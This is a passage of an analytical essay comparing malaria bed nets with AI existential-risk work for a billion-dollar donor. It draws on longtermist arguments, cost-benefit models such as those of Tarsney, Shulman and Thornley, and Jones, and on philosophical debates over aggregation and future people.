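Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission matters a great deal in a report about AI risk, because many people who worry about AI also expect that a safe superintelligence could control other threats. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that such a system might permanently suppress every other existential risk, and gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

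Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies much as Chappell did, that a small chance of this is enough to change the result. Suppose the donor gives a 5 per cent credence to a fall to 0.01 per cent after this century, and 95 per cent to a constant 20 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

(0.05 × 200) + (0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 10 centuries

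That is about a hundred times as much as under constant risk. Even a credence of 1 in 2,000 in the hypothesis roughly doubles the value. Thorstad's doubts about the three arguments are reasonable, but they don't show that the hypothesis is that improbable.

The averaging still requires a credence in lasting safety. When a reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism* asked why that chance should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the author called it a subjective judgement, the kind of probability Thorstad objects to. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post noted that the argument began with dangerous technology that threatens a great many future people, but now also requires a technology that could make humanity almost perfectly safe. People who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept this.

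### Tarsney's fading influence

Even if humanity survives, the effect of anything we do now may fade. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. The first funds public health work that produces 10,000 years of healthy life, and the second slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years.

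Later events can cancel that second benefit in two ways. A catastrophe may destroy the civilisation anyway, or, if humanity has died out, another intelligent species may evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the money worked. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate, that rate acts as a discount rate on all later benefits.

Tarsney chooses most of his other numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years would raise the chance of survival by 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $1 million would have a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is 500,000 times higher.

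The result depends heavily on whether people settle other stars. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star, reducing existential risk does more good than public health as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, such events must happen less often than about once every 80 million years. Tarsney considers the first condition plausible and the second extremely demanding. With Greaves and MacAskill's more optimistic rate, however, the limit for staying on Earth rises to about 0.6 per cent a year, or once every 170 years.

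Uncertainty again strengthens the case for the distant future. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling the stars. If it does settle them, he thinks it would also be overconfident to give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events are as rare as one in a million years. The combined probability is one in a million, yet that is enough to make the existential-risk work at least 47 times as good as the public health work.

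But nearly all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million scenario and a 2 in 100 trillion chance of making a difference. The combined probability is 2 in 10^20, lower than the chance that Bostrom's mugger is telling the truth. Tarsney accepts that someone who distrusts such small probabilities can still object, though the case relies on them much less with more optimistic inputs. He also finds some reason to care more about the next thousands or millions of years than about the billions after them. If cancelling events come once in 100,000 years on average, 99 per cent of the benefit arrives within about the first million years.

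Unlike Thorstad's pessimists, Tarsney doesn't need to assume that the risk will keep falling. He calls the time of perils plausible but speculative. He counts benefits only after a thousand years, when he thinks any such period would probably be mostly over.

### If the danger is only years away

Time discounting reduces the weight of people who might live later far more than that of people alive now. Suppose an AI catastrophe would happen in ten years, and the donor discounts at 1 per cent a year. The deaths of the 8 billion people alive today lose just under a tenth of their weight. The 10^14 later lives shrink to the equivalent of about 9 billion, a fall of more than 99.99 per cent.

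Without discounting, people alive now make up less than one ten-thousandth of what is at stake. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year they make up over two-fifths of it, and at 3 per cent about seven-tenths. Discounting also makes the total far smaller. A 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe would be worth about 163,000 lives at 1 per cent, slightly fewer than the nets would save, and about 84,000 at 3 per cent.

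## The comparison when only people alive now are counted

A donor may reject the idea that people who don't exist yet can outweigh children who will die of malaria this year. Suppose she drops future generations altogether and counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today. A 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing all their deaths is then worth:

8.2 billion × 0.00001 = 82,000 lives

At a round $5,000 a life, a billion dollars spent on malaria nets saves 200,000 people. At GiveWell's current average of $5,500, it saves about 182,000. Either way, the nets save more than twice as many.

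### The break-even probability

AI work and the nets save the same expected number of lives when the AI work's chance of averting the catastrophe, multiplied by 8.2 billion, equals the number of lives the nets would save. At $5,000 a life, the nets would save 200,000 lives, so the break-even chance is 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or 1 in 41,000. If saving a life with nets costs *c* dollars, the break-even chance is 1 in 8.2 × *c*, so AI work compares better as nets get more expensive.

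Saving a life gets more expensive as charities use up the best opportunities. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that could save lives for $5,000 each with its first $1 million and for $8,000 each with the next $2 million. The average is about $6,700 a life, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000.

Anyone with a billion dollars to give in 2026 will find fewer of the most cost-effective grants left to fund. In July the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) warns other donors that the extra money will make further gifts less cost-effective. GiveWell has already lowered its minimum standard for grants from 8 to 6 times its benchmark.

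That standard can be used to estimate roughly what the last lives saved cost. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) rates the large Congo grant at 16 times the benchmark, and it should avert deaths at about $4,100 each. A grant with the same mix of benefits that only just reached 6 times the benchmark would cost about $11,000 per death averted.

| Cost of saving a life with nets | Lives saved by $1 billion | Break-even probability for AI work |
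|---|---|---|
| $4,100 (the Congo grant) | 244,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| $5,500 (GiveWell's average) | 182,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| $8,000 | 125,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| $11,000 (GiveWell's minimum standard) | 91,000 | 1 in 90,000 |

A chance of 1 in 100,000 is too small in every row. It would be enough only if nets cost more than about $12,200 per life saved. In the last row, though, nets are ahead by only about 10 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate.

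### Higher risks and weaker effects

Greaves and MacAskill meant their estimate of 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound. The weaker of its two inputs is the assumption that a billion dollars would avert 1 per cent of AI catastrophes. The next table shows how many people alive now the money would save, in expectation, if either input changes.

| Baseline risk | Averts 0.01% of it | Averts 0.1% of it | Averts 1% of it |
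|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 820 | 8,200 | 82,000 |
| 1% | 8,200 | 82,000 | 820,000 |
| 10% (median in the latest AI Impacts survey) | 82,000 | 820,000 | 8.2 million |

With a baseline risk of 0.1 per cent, the money would have to avert 2.2 per cent of the risk to match the 182,000 lives saved by nets. With a risk of 10 per cent, it would have to avert only 0.022 per cent. So a donor who accepts the survey's median can prefer AI work without counting future people, even if Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 per cent for the share of the risk averted is 45 times too high.

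But the survey's 10 per cent includes futures in which people permanently lose control and go on living, and the survey question set no deadline. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 per cent covers a century, and nearly everyone alive now will have died of something else before it ends. These details matter a great deal when only people alive now are counted, though they hardly matter when all generations are.

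Counting years of life instead of lives widens the gap. A small child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, so saving 182,000 such children would add about 10.9 million years of life. Life tables that Shulman and Thornley use imply that the average American has about 44 years left. If that is also roughly true of the world, an AI catastrophe tomorrow would take an average of 44 years from each person, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it would save 3.6 million years in expectation. The break-even probability rises from 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 33,000.

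The chance of success that AI work needs to match the nets rises much further if the catastrophe could come at any time in the next hundred years. Suppose people's ages are spread evenly and everyone lives to 88, which again leaves the average person 44 more years. A catastrophe that is equally likely in each year of the century would then take an average of only 13 years from each person alive today, because many would already have died and the rest would be old. AI work would need about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success to match the nets. When only people alive now are counted, those who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have a much stronger case than those who expect it late in the century, even if both groups estimate the same total risk.

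### A chain of 10 per cent steps

A calculation on the effective altruism forum shows how easily the verdict can go the other way. It multiplies five numbers:

1. AI has a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone.
2. Some set of measures would reduce that risk by a tenth.
3. People have a 10 per cent chance of identifying those measures.
4. If they do, they have a 10 per cent chance of carrying them out successfully.
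5. Extinction would kill 8 billion people.

The result is 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 480,000 lives. At $4,000 per life saved with nets, the plan is a better buy than nets if it costs less than $1.92 billion.

The forum writer who made this calculation edits AI safety research for a living but donates to malaria nets, because steps 3 and 4 seemed far too optimistic. Safety work makes a difference only outside the many possible worlds where the problem solves itself and the many where nobody can stop the disaster, and the writer saw no good reason to assume that our world is one where it does. Governments and companies would also have to agree on whatever measures researchers found.

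A commenter replied that the calculation might count some obstacles twice, since commercial pressure and the lack of a second chance appear under both steps. The commenter also thought that a smaller group agreeing on a more limited goal might be enough. The writer largely conceded that these supporting points were the weakest part of the case. Settling any single point would not settle the comparison, because small changes in the estimates could reverse the result. At a cost of $1 billion, the plan would tie with nets at $5,500 a life if both steps had a chance of about 6 per cent instead of 10, and nobody can tell those two chances apart by reflection.

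### What governments should pay

Governments use a different test. They estimate how much citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death, often from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

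Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From Toby Ord's estimates they derive a 17 per cent risk over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they think, reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation for the United States is deliberately cautious:

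1. With a world population below 9 billion, the reduction lowers each American's risk of death by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected American deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

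So the measures pass a cost-benefit test, and about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

They support the 0.1-percentage-point estimate by asking the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Their case is stronger for pandemics, because the measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented outbreaks like COVID-19, which has already happened.

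The same programme looks less cost-effective than malaria nets. It costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is less than a third of what the government is willing to pay but 400 times the cost of saving a child with nets. Counting all 5 billion deaths worldwide lowers the cost to $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points.

AI safety might be more cost-effective than the programme as a whole, since Shulman and Thornley allot it at most $10 billion of the total. They don't say how much of the reduction in risk it would provide. To match nets at $5,500 per life saved, that $10 billion would have to reduce the risk by about 0.036 percentage points, a little over a third of the minimum reduction they claim for the whole programme.

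### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches even larger sums for AI alone. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that great. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than the country's yearly GDP per person, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death.

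In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years. Then a single extinction risk either strikes or passes for good. If they have spent *n* years' worth of GDP on safety by that time, the remaining risk is:

baseline risk × [1 − *φ* + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^*n*]

Here *φ* is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove. Jones sets both at a half and the baseline risk at 1 per cent, so spending one year's GDP would reduce the risk to 0.75 per cent. He gives future generations no weight.

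In the model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the inputs varied, with the baseline risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the right amount at 1 per cent of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

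The 15.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $136,000 per American, at a GDP of $86,000 a head. It would lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include the full benefit but only one of the ten years of spending. With all ten years counted, even the first dollar is worth spending only if the baseline risk is above about 2.5 per cent. The medians in surveys of AI researchers are higher than that, so large budgets could still be justified, but not at the cautious 1 per cent that makes Jones's result so striking.

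His simpler estimate avoids this problem. If raising the safety budget by 1 per cent would reduce the risk by 0.01 per cent, the best total budget is 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per American. But the 0.01 is another guess. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions it and several other parts of the argument in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He points out that the costs of fighting COVID were well defined, whereas it is unclear what the AI money would buy. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI, so safety spending is hard to treat as a separate item. He also asks whether human extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, as the method assumes. If people think it is worse, the method sets the budget too low.

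A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* feared that spending $100 billion a year on AI risk might do net harm. In Jones's formula more spending never raises the risk, so it can't represent this possibility.

On Jones's baseline, a donor would also save far more present lives by funding nets than by reducing AI risk. If spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, a billion dollars has roughly a 1 in 12 million chance of averting extinction. That is worth about 660 present lives in expectation, compared with 182,000 from nets. Jones assumes ten times the baseline risk that Greaves and MacAskill do, but he also assumes that each dollar removes a far smaller share of it.

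### Why a government and a donor can disagree

A government that values each American life at $10 million should spend a billion dollars if doing so saves at least 100 Americans in expectation. With 330 million people to protect, it needs only a 1 in 3.3 million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill them all. The donor needs a higher chance, 1 in 45,000, because she could instead buy bed nets, which save lives for far less than $10 million each.

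Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000 lies between the two. If it is right, spending on AI safety saves American lives at about $300,000 each, which is an excellent purchase for the US government but the wrong one for a donor who wants to save as many people alive today as she can. We therefore can't conclude from what Americans would pay to be safer that AI work is the best use of charitable money.

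### Lives that AI might save

So far the calculation has included only AI's risks. If AI also cures diseases or makes poor countries rich, people alive now have something to lose from delaying it.

In earlier work summarised in his slides, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year. People whose enjoyment of extra income declines slowly as they get richer would accept a 33 per cent risk. More cautious people would accept 2 per cent or less, since they would rather live longer than own more. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25 per cent, because to them dying of AI is no worse than dying of cancer. *The AI Dilemma* summarises that work for non-economists and extends the model, finding that the case for taking large risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

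About 60 million people die each year. If AI would one day halve that number, each day of delay would lead to about 82,000 more deaths, which is as many lives as the billion dollars is expected to save. A project that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe but delayed such medicine by a day would therefore have no net expected benefit for people alive now. Much safety research causes no delay, and some may bring the benefits sooner by making AI reliable enough to use. The objection is much stronger against a long pause. A one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to offset 30 million additional deaths.

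The prospect of such benefits can also be a reason to fund nets. Coefficient Giving expects that AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health charity. This is one reason it spends its health money sooner, since a child who dies this year can't benefit from later wealth.

### Which arguments need the far future

A government can justify ordinary spending on AI safety, such as funding for research, testing and international agreements, by the benefit to its present citizens alone, provided it believes that the money has some modest effect. Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on longtermism. A donor can also justify giving without counting future people if she thinks that the risk over the next decade or two is several per cent and that a billion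 dollars would avert a few thousandths of that risk.

On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, counting only the present generation is not enough to favor giving to reduce AI risk. Adding ten billion future people, far fewer than 10^14, would be enough to change the result if the donor counts the loss of a future life as equal to a death. About that many people will be born in the next century at 100 million births a year.

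The case for some proposals depends almost entirely on the far future. Refuges that let a few survivors rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should build them only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for their descendants' sake. They think some measures would cost the present generation too much, such as self-sustaining underground colonies and large salaries to keep researchers away from technologies with very small risks.

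The claim that AI safety should come before everything else also depends on counting people in the far future. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone tomorrow, removing that risk would save 820 million present lives in expectation. If a life can be saved elsewhere for $5,500, any spending on this beyond $4.5 trillion would do more good elsewhere. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the same calculation would justify spending thousands of times as much, far more than the world produces in a year.

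## What is owed to people in need today

If 10^14 future lives are at stake, a billion dollars spent on AI work does about 5,500 times as much expected good as the same money spent on malaria nets. A donor could accept that figure and still think she ought to buy the nets. Most people believe that a surgeon must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though five survivors are better than one. So what someone ought to do can differ from what would be best, and several moral objections to putting AI first rely on that difference.

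### Identified and statistical lives

When miners are trapped underground, a country will often spend far more to rescue them than it would spend on safety measures that would prevent as many deaths. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between identified lives, such as the miners', and statistical lives, which a policy saves without anyone knowing whose they are.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends giving some priority to identified people. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) gives a simplified version of his main case. A million children will die unless they all get one of two vaccines. The first leaves every child with a 1 per cent chance of dying. The second fully protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it will certainly kill. Ten thousand children die either way, but the first vaccine seems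 clearly better because it doesn't condemn any particular child to certain death.

The priority given to identified lives can't be absolute. Mogensen points out in *Staking Our Future* that a person who always put identified lives first would treat one dying patient instead of vaccinating a population, even if the vaccine would save millions or trillions. Frick avoids this result by treating the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that make an act right.

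The objection also supports malaria nets less than it seems to, because nobody will ever know which children the nets saved. A donor who cared most about identified people would instead pay to treat patients she could meet. At $1 million a patient, her billion dollars would save 1,000 of them, while nets would save about 182,000 children. If she prefers the nets, she already accepts that enough statistical lives outweigh identified ones.

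### Small chances for many people

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a bystander who sees a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. She can stop the train, but this will make its passengers late. Most people think she must stop it, however many passengers there are. Yet if harms simply add up, enough delays would be worse than one death.

Curran argues that small claims may not add up against a grave one when we decide what to do, even if they do add up when we judge which outcome is better. Each passenger suffers only their own delay, so nobody suffers the combined delay. The philosopher Frances Kamm adds that weighing other people's minor inconvenience against the man's life is disrespectful to him.

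Philosophers disagree about when people's claims can be added together. John Taurek rejects adding them up at all. Kamm, Thomas Scanlon and Alex Voorhoeve allow it when the harms are similar enough in seriousness. On their view, we may save ten people from severe disability instead of saving one from death, but we may not let someone die to cure headaches, however many there are.

Curran applies the idea to AI with the example of a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a 1 in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and his money would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but it would improve each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. Curran thinks that someone who would stop the train should have similar doubts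 about the research.

The standard counterexample proceeds in small steps. Suppose we can save either one person from agony or a large number of people from slightly less intense pain. Surely we should help the larger number. If we repeat the choice with milder harms and bigger crowds, we eventually leave someone in agony to spare a huge crowd a moment's annoyance. Mogensen accepts that this would be the better outcome, because "better than" is transitive, but he denies that we ought to bring it about, because he thinks "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive.

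In the billion-dollar choice, much depends on whether the donor takes what philosophers call the ex ante or the ex post perspective. Ex ante, she asks how much her money improves each person's chances. Ex post, she considers the person who would die without her help, whoever that turns out to be, and discounts that person's claim by the chance that her money makes the difference.

| Use of a billion dollars | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Improvement in one person's chances | Chance that the money saves anyone |
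|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patients, at $1 million each | 1,000 | near certainty | near certainty |
| Malaria nets | 182,000 | about 1 in 900 for each net | near certainty |
| AI work, at Greaves and MacAskill's rate | 82,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Ex ante, the nets and the AI work both give people a small chance of being saved, though the chance from the nets is about a hundred times larger. A donor who always met the strongest claim would fund the patients. Ex post, the nets look much better than the AI work, because they will almost certainly save somebody. But Frick's vaccine case is an argument for the ex ante view, since the two vaccines look the same ex post. A donor therefore can't easily use Frick's argument to defend identified people and then switch to the ex post view to defend the nets.

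Neither perspective counts against a very large and effective effort to make AI safe. Suppose governments could reduce the risk that AI kills everyone from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. That would protect each person alive about as much as eliminating the risk of malaria would protect a newborn in the Congo, where malaria contributes to the deaths of about 4.7 per cent of children before age five. The objection applies to donations that change each person's risk only slightly.

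### People who may never exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction would wrong the people it killed, but not the people who would otherwise have been born, because they would never exist to complain. A donor who agrees can leave most of the 10^14 lives out of the calculation. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran similarly argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, the theory that we must be able to justify our actions to each individual they affect.

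The usual counterexample is a child whose life would contain nothing but suffering. Most people think it would be wrong to create such a child, even though the child would not exist to benefit if we refrained. Chappell uses this case in *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* to argue that we can also have reasons to create happy people for their own sake. Narveson's supporters have to explain why the misery a person would experience is a reason not to create them if the happiness they would experience is no reason to do so.

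A related difficulty affects attempts to improve future lives without changing how many there are. Any large policy affects which people are born, so the people who enjoy the better future would not have existed without the policy. The policy therefore does not make them better off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Mogensen gives the example of a woman named Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Assuming that blindness makes a life go somewhat worse, many people think she ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but doubts that she is obliged to wait. She could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were having no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were having the sighted one. He thinks nobody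 has explained well why choosing the blind child over the sighted one should be wrong.

He then imagines that Hiroko faces the same choice repeatedly. If she is permitted to conceive without waiting in one case, she is presumably permitted to do so in every case, and the total value she gives up can grow without limit. So even enormous stakes may not create an obligation when the choice determines who will exist.

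Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Almost all of its expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If changing who will exist cancelled our obligations, governments would owe future generations hardly any action on climate. Mogensen could still say that such action would be better, but most people think governments are obliged to take it. This is a strong reply when some future people will exist whatever we do, but it doesn't show that we owe anything to people who will never exist if humanity dies out.

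### Repair before beneficence

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries uphold trade, lending and property rules that foreseeably keep people poor. If he is right, these countries have a duty of justice, rather than charity, to stop the harm and compensate the poor for it.

In that case, part of the donor's billion might not be hers to spend on the best cause. A company that poisoned a town's water could not give the victims' compensation to AI researchers, even if the research would do more good.

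But repair doesn't always come first. A man on his way to repay a debt should stop for a drowning child even if it makes him late, and a longtermist could describe preventing extinction as a rescue. The argument also doesn't favor malaria nets in particular, because wrongdoers owe compensation to the people they wronged, who may not be the people whose lives cost least to save. The argument is therefore most relevant to governments, and to donors whose wealth came from harming others.

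### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap between what is best and what we ought to do without assuming that people must always maximise the good. Their stakes-sensitivity argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a great deal of good is at stake, no serious moral prohibition is in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, a person ought to choose an option close to the best.
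2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option close to the best.

They have argued that the near-best options in such decisions are the ones that are near-best for the far future. It follows that people ought to choose from those options.

The first premise is modest in some ways, since it is compatible with the views that torture is always wrong and that parents may always save their own child. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the argument could justify atrocities such as the Terror of the French Revolution, partly because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. They support the premise by pointing to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives.

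Scanlon's best-known example is a problem for the premise. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks, but rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for its viewers. If enough people are watching and their enjoyment can be added together, the premise implies that we should leave him there until the match ends. Mogensen and Heikkinen used cases of this kind against an earlier version of the premise. Greaves and MacAskill have since added qualifications, but these don't avoid the problem, because leaving Jones there breaks no prohibition on harming people and rescuing him would require little sacrifice from the rescuer.

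Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small benefits would have implausible implications in other cases. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to improve any other person's prospects only slightly, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or join an important protest. Yet in at least some of these cases the person ought to act, and the reason seems to be the size of the stakes. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of the examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. This weakens their reply when the alternative is treating dying patients, but less so when it is distributing malaria nets, since no one can identify in advance the people whom the nets will save.

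A longtermist could instead limit the premise to cases where the harms on each side are similarly grave. Death from AI is as bad as death from malaria, so the donor's two options would pass this test if it left out probability. Heikkinen considers such a limit but advises against it, because he thinks almost every real longtermist project offers either modest benefits or tiny chances of large ones. He thinks longtermists would do better to argue that claims always add up.

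Charlotte Unruh objects to the premise for a different reason. She thinks the duty to help others is limited: people must help often enough, but have no general duty to choose what is best for others, even when doing so would take little sacrifice. In reply, *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* describes someone whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. Refusing to press it because rescue doesn't advance the cause of music would be indecent. If a second button supported the arts and the person could activate only one, some people might think either choice permissible. But if the first button would avert a genocide, the person should press it.

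Chappell is convincing about rescues that require no sacrifice, but the donor who buys nets isn't giving up lives for music. He also grants that his conclusion may not be about duty, because by "ought" he means what a good person would choose after thinking it through. The donor could agree with him about what a good person would choose and still do nothing wrong by buying nets.

The second premise depends on the estimates. If the baseline risk and the effect of the money are as low as in Greaves and MacAskill's pessimistic example, the nets do more good, so the stakes favour them. If Pogge is right and the donor owes compensation, a serious prohibition may apply. Someone who has already decided to give the money away easily meets the condition about sacrifice, since both charities cost her the same. The condition is harder to meet for a society asked to devote much of its income to the far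 future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this case is less clear, but think society is far from the limit of what morality could require.

### Attention to the harms AI does now

AI already harms people. In 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make a chatbot safer. Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. When thousands of people called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that regulators should focus on what companies were already doing.

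An article in The Wire asks why the people who build AI and profit from it are leading the warnings about existential risk. One of its answers is that warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm their products do now. The critics also have a plausible mechanism, since a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, and a company that helps set the agenda might prefer rules for machines that don't exist yet to rules for the products it sells.

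In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested how warnings about existential risk from AI affect the public. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about different risks.

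Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes described the catastrophe stories as "sci-fi doom". Any bias she had probably didn't favour people who warn about extinction.

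The experiments are good evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make readers forget present harms. But money and parliamentary time are scarce in a way that worry isn't, and nobody in the study had to divide a budget or choose which bill to debate first. Participants also read a few headlines, not years of coverage, and the study didn't test the legislators, editors and funders who set priorities. So it doesn't show whether warnings about extinction have changed which laws pass or which research gets funded.

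Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings that AI could cause human extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect the danger with their own lives. They report that concern about AI rises more when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people campaigning to prevent an AI catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

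### Dividing the money between outlooks

A donor may remain unsure which of these moral arguments is right. If she weights the stakes under each outlook by her credence in it, all her money will tend to go to longtermist causes. Suppose she gives 1 per cent credence to an outlook on which AI work is 5,500 times as good as nets, and 99 per cent to one on which only nets do any good. If nets have the same value under both, AI work is still 55 times as good in expectation.

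Worldview diversification avoids this by giving each plausible outlook its own budget, which goes to whatever does the most good by that outlook's standards. If she has 70 per cent credence in an outlook that puts present people first and 30 per cent in longtermism, she could spend $700 million on nets and $300 million on AI. The nets would save about 127,000 people, and the AI money would have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

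Karnofsky defended this approach in 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy, partly because returns usually fall as spending on a cause rises. He also appealed to fairness, arguing that supporters of each outlook might agree to share if they had to choose a rule before they knew which outlook would have the most at stake. He added that a foundation working in several fields gains expertise it can use if it changes its mind. Cotra, who described the train to crazy town, likewise wanted to avoid relying entirely on one line of philosophical argument.

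Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, defends diversification as a policy for people who reason imperfectly. An ideal reasoner might put everything on the option with the highest expected value, but people may miscalculate it. If they diversify and wrongly take a speculative outlook seriously, they lose only the share they gave it. Diversifying also protects them from ignoring a strange idea that turns out to be right.

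Chappell applies this mainly to society as a whole, so individuals can still specialise. If everyone else neglects a cause, one donor might do the most to diversify society's giving by putting all her money into it.

One reader of his post objected that maximising expected value already leads to diversification, because the best cause becomes less cost-effective as it receives more money. Another replied that few donors are rich enough for this to matter. A billion dollars may be enough, but on the donor's numbers the first dollar spent on AI does so much more expected good than a dollar spent on the nets that returns would have to fall very far before she switched.

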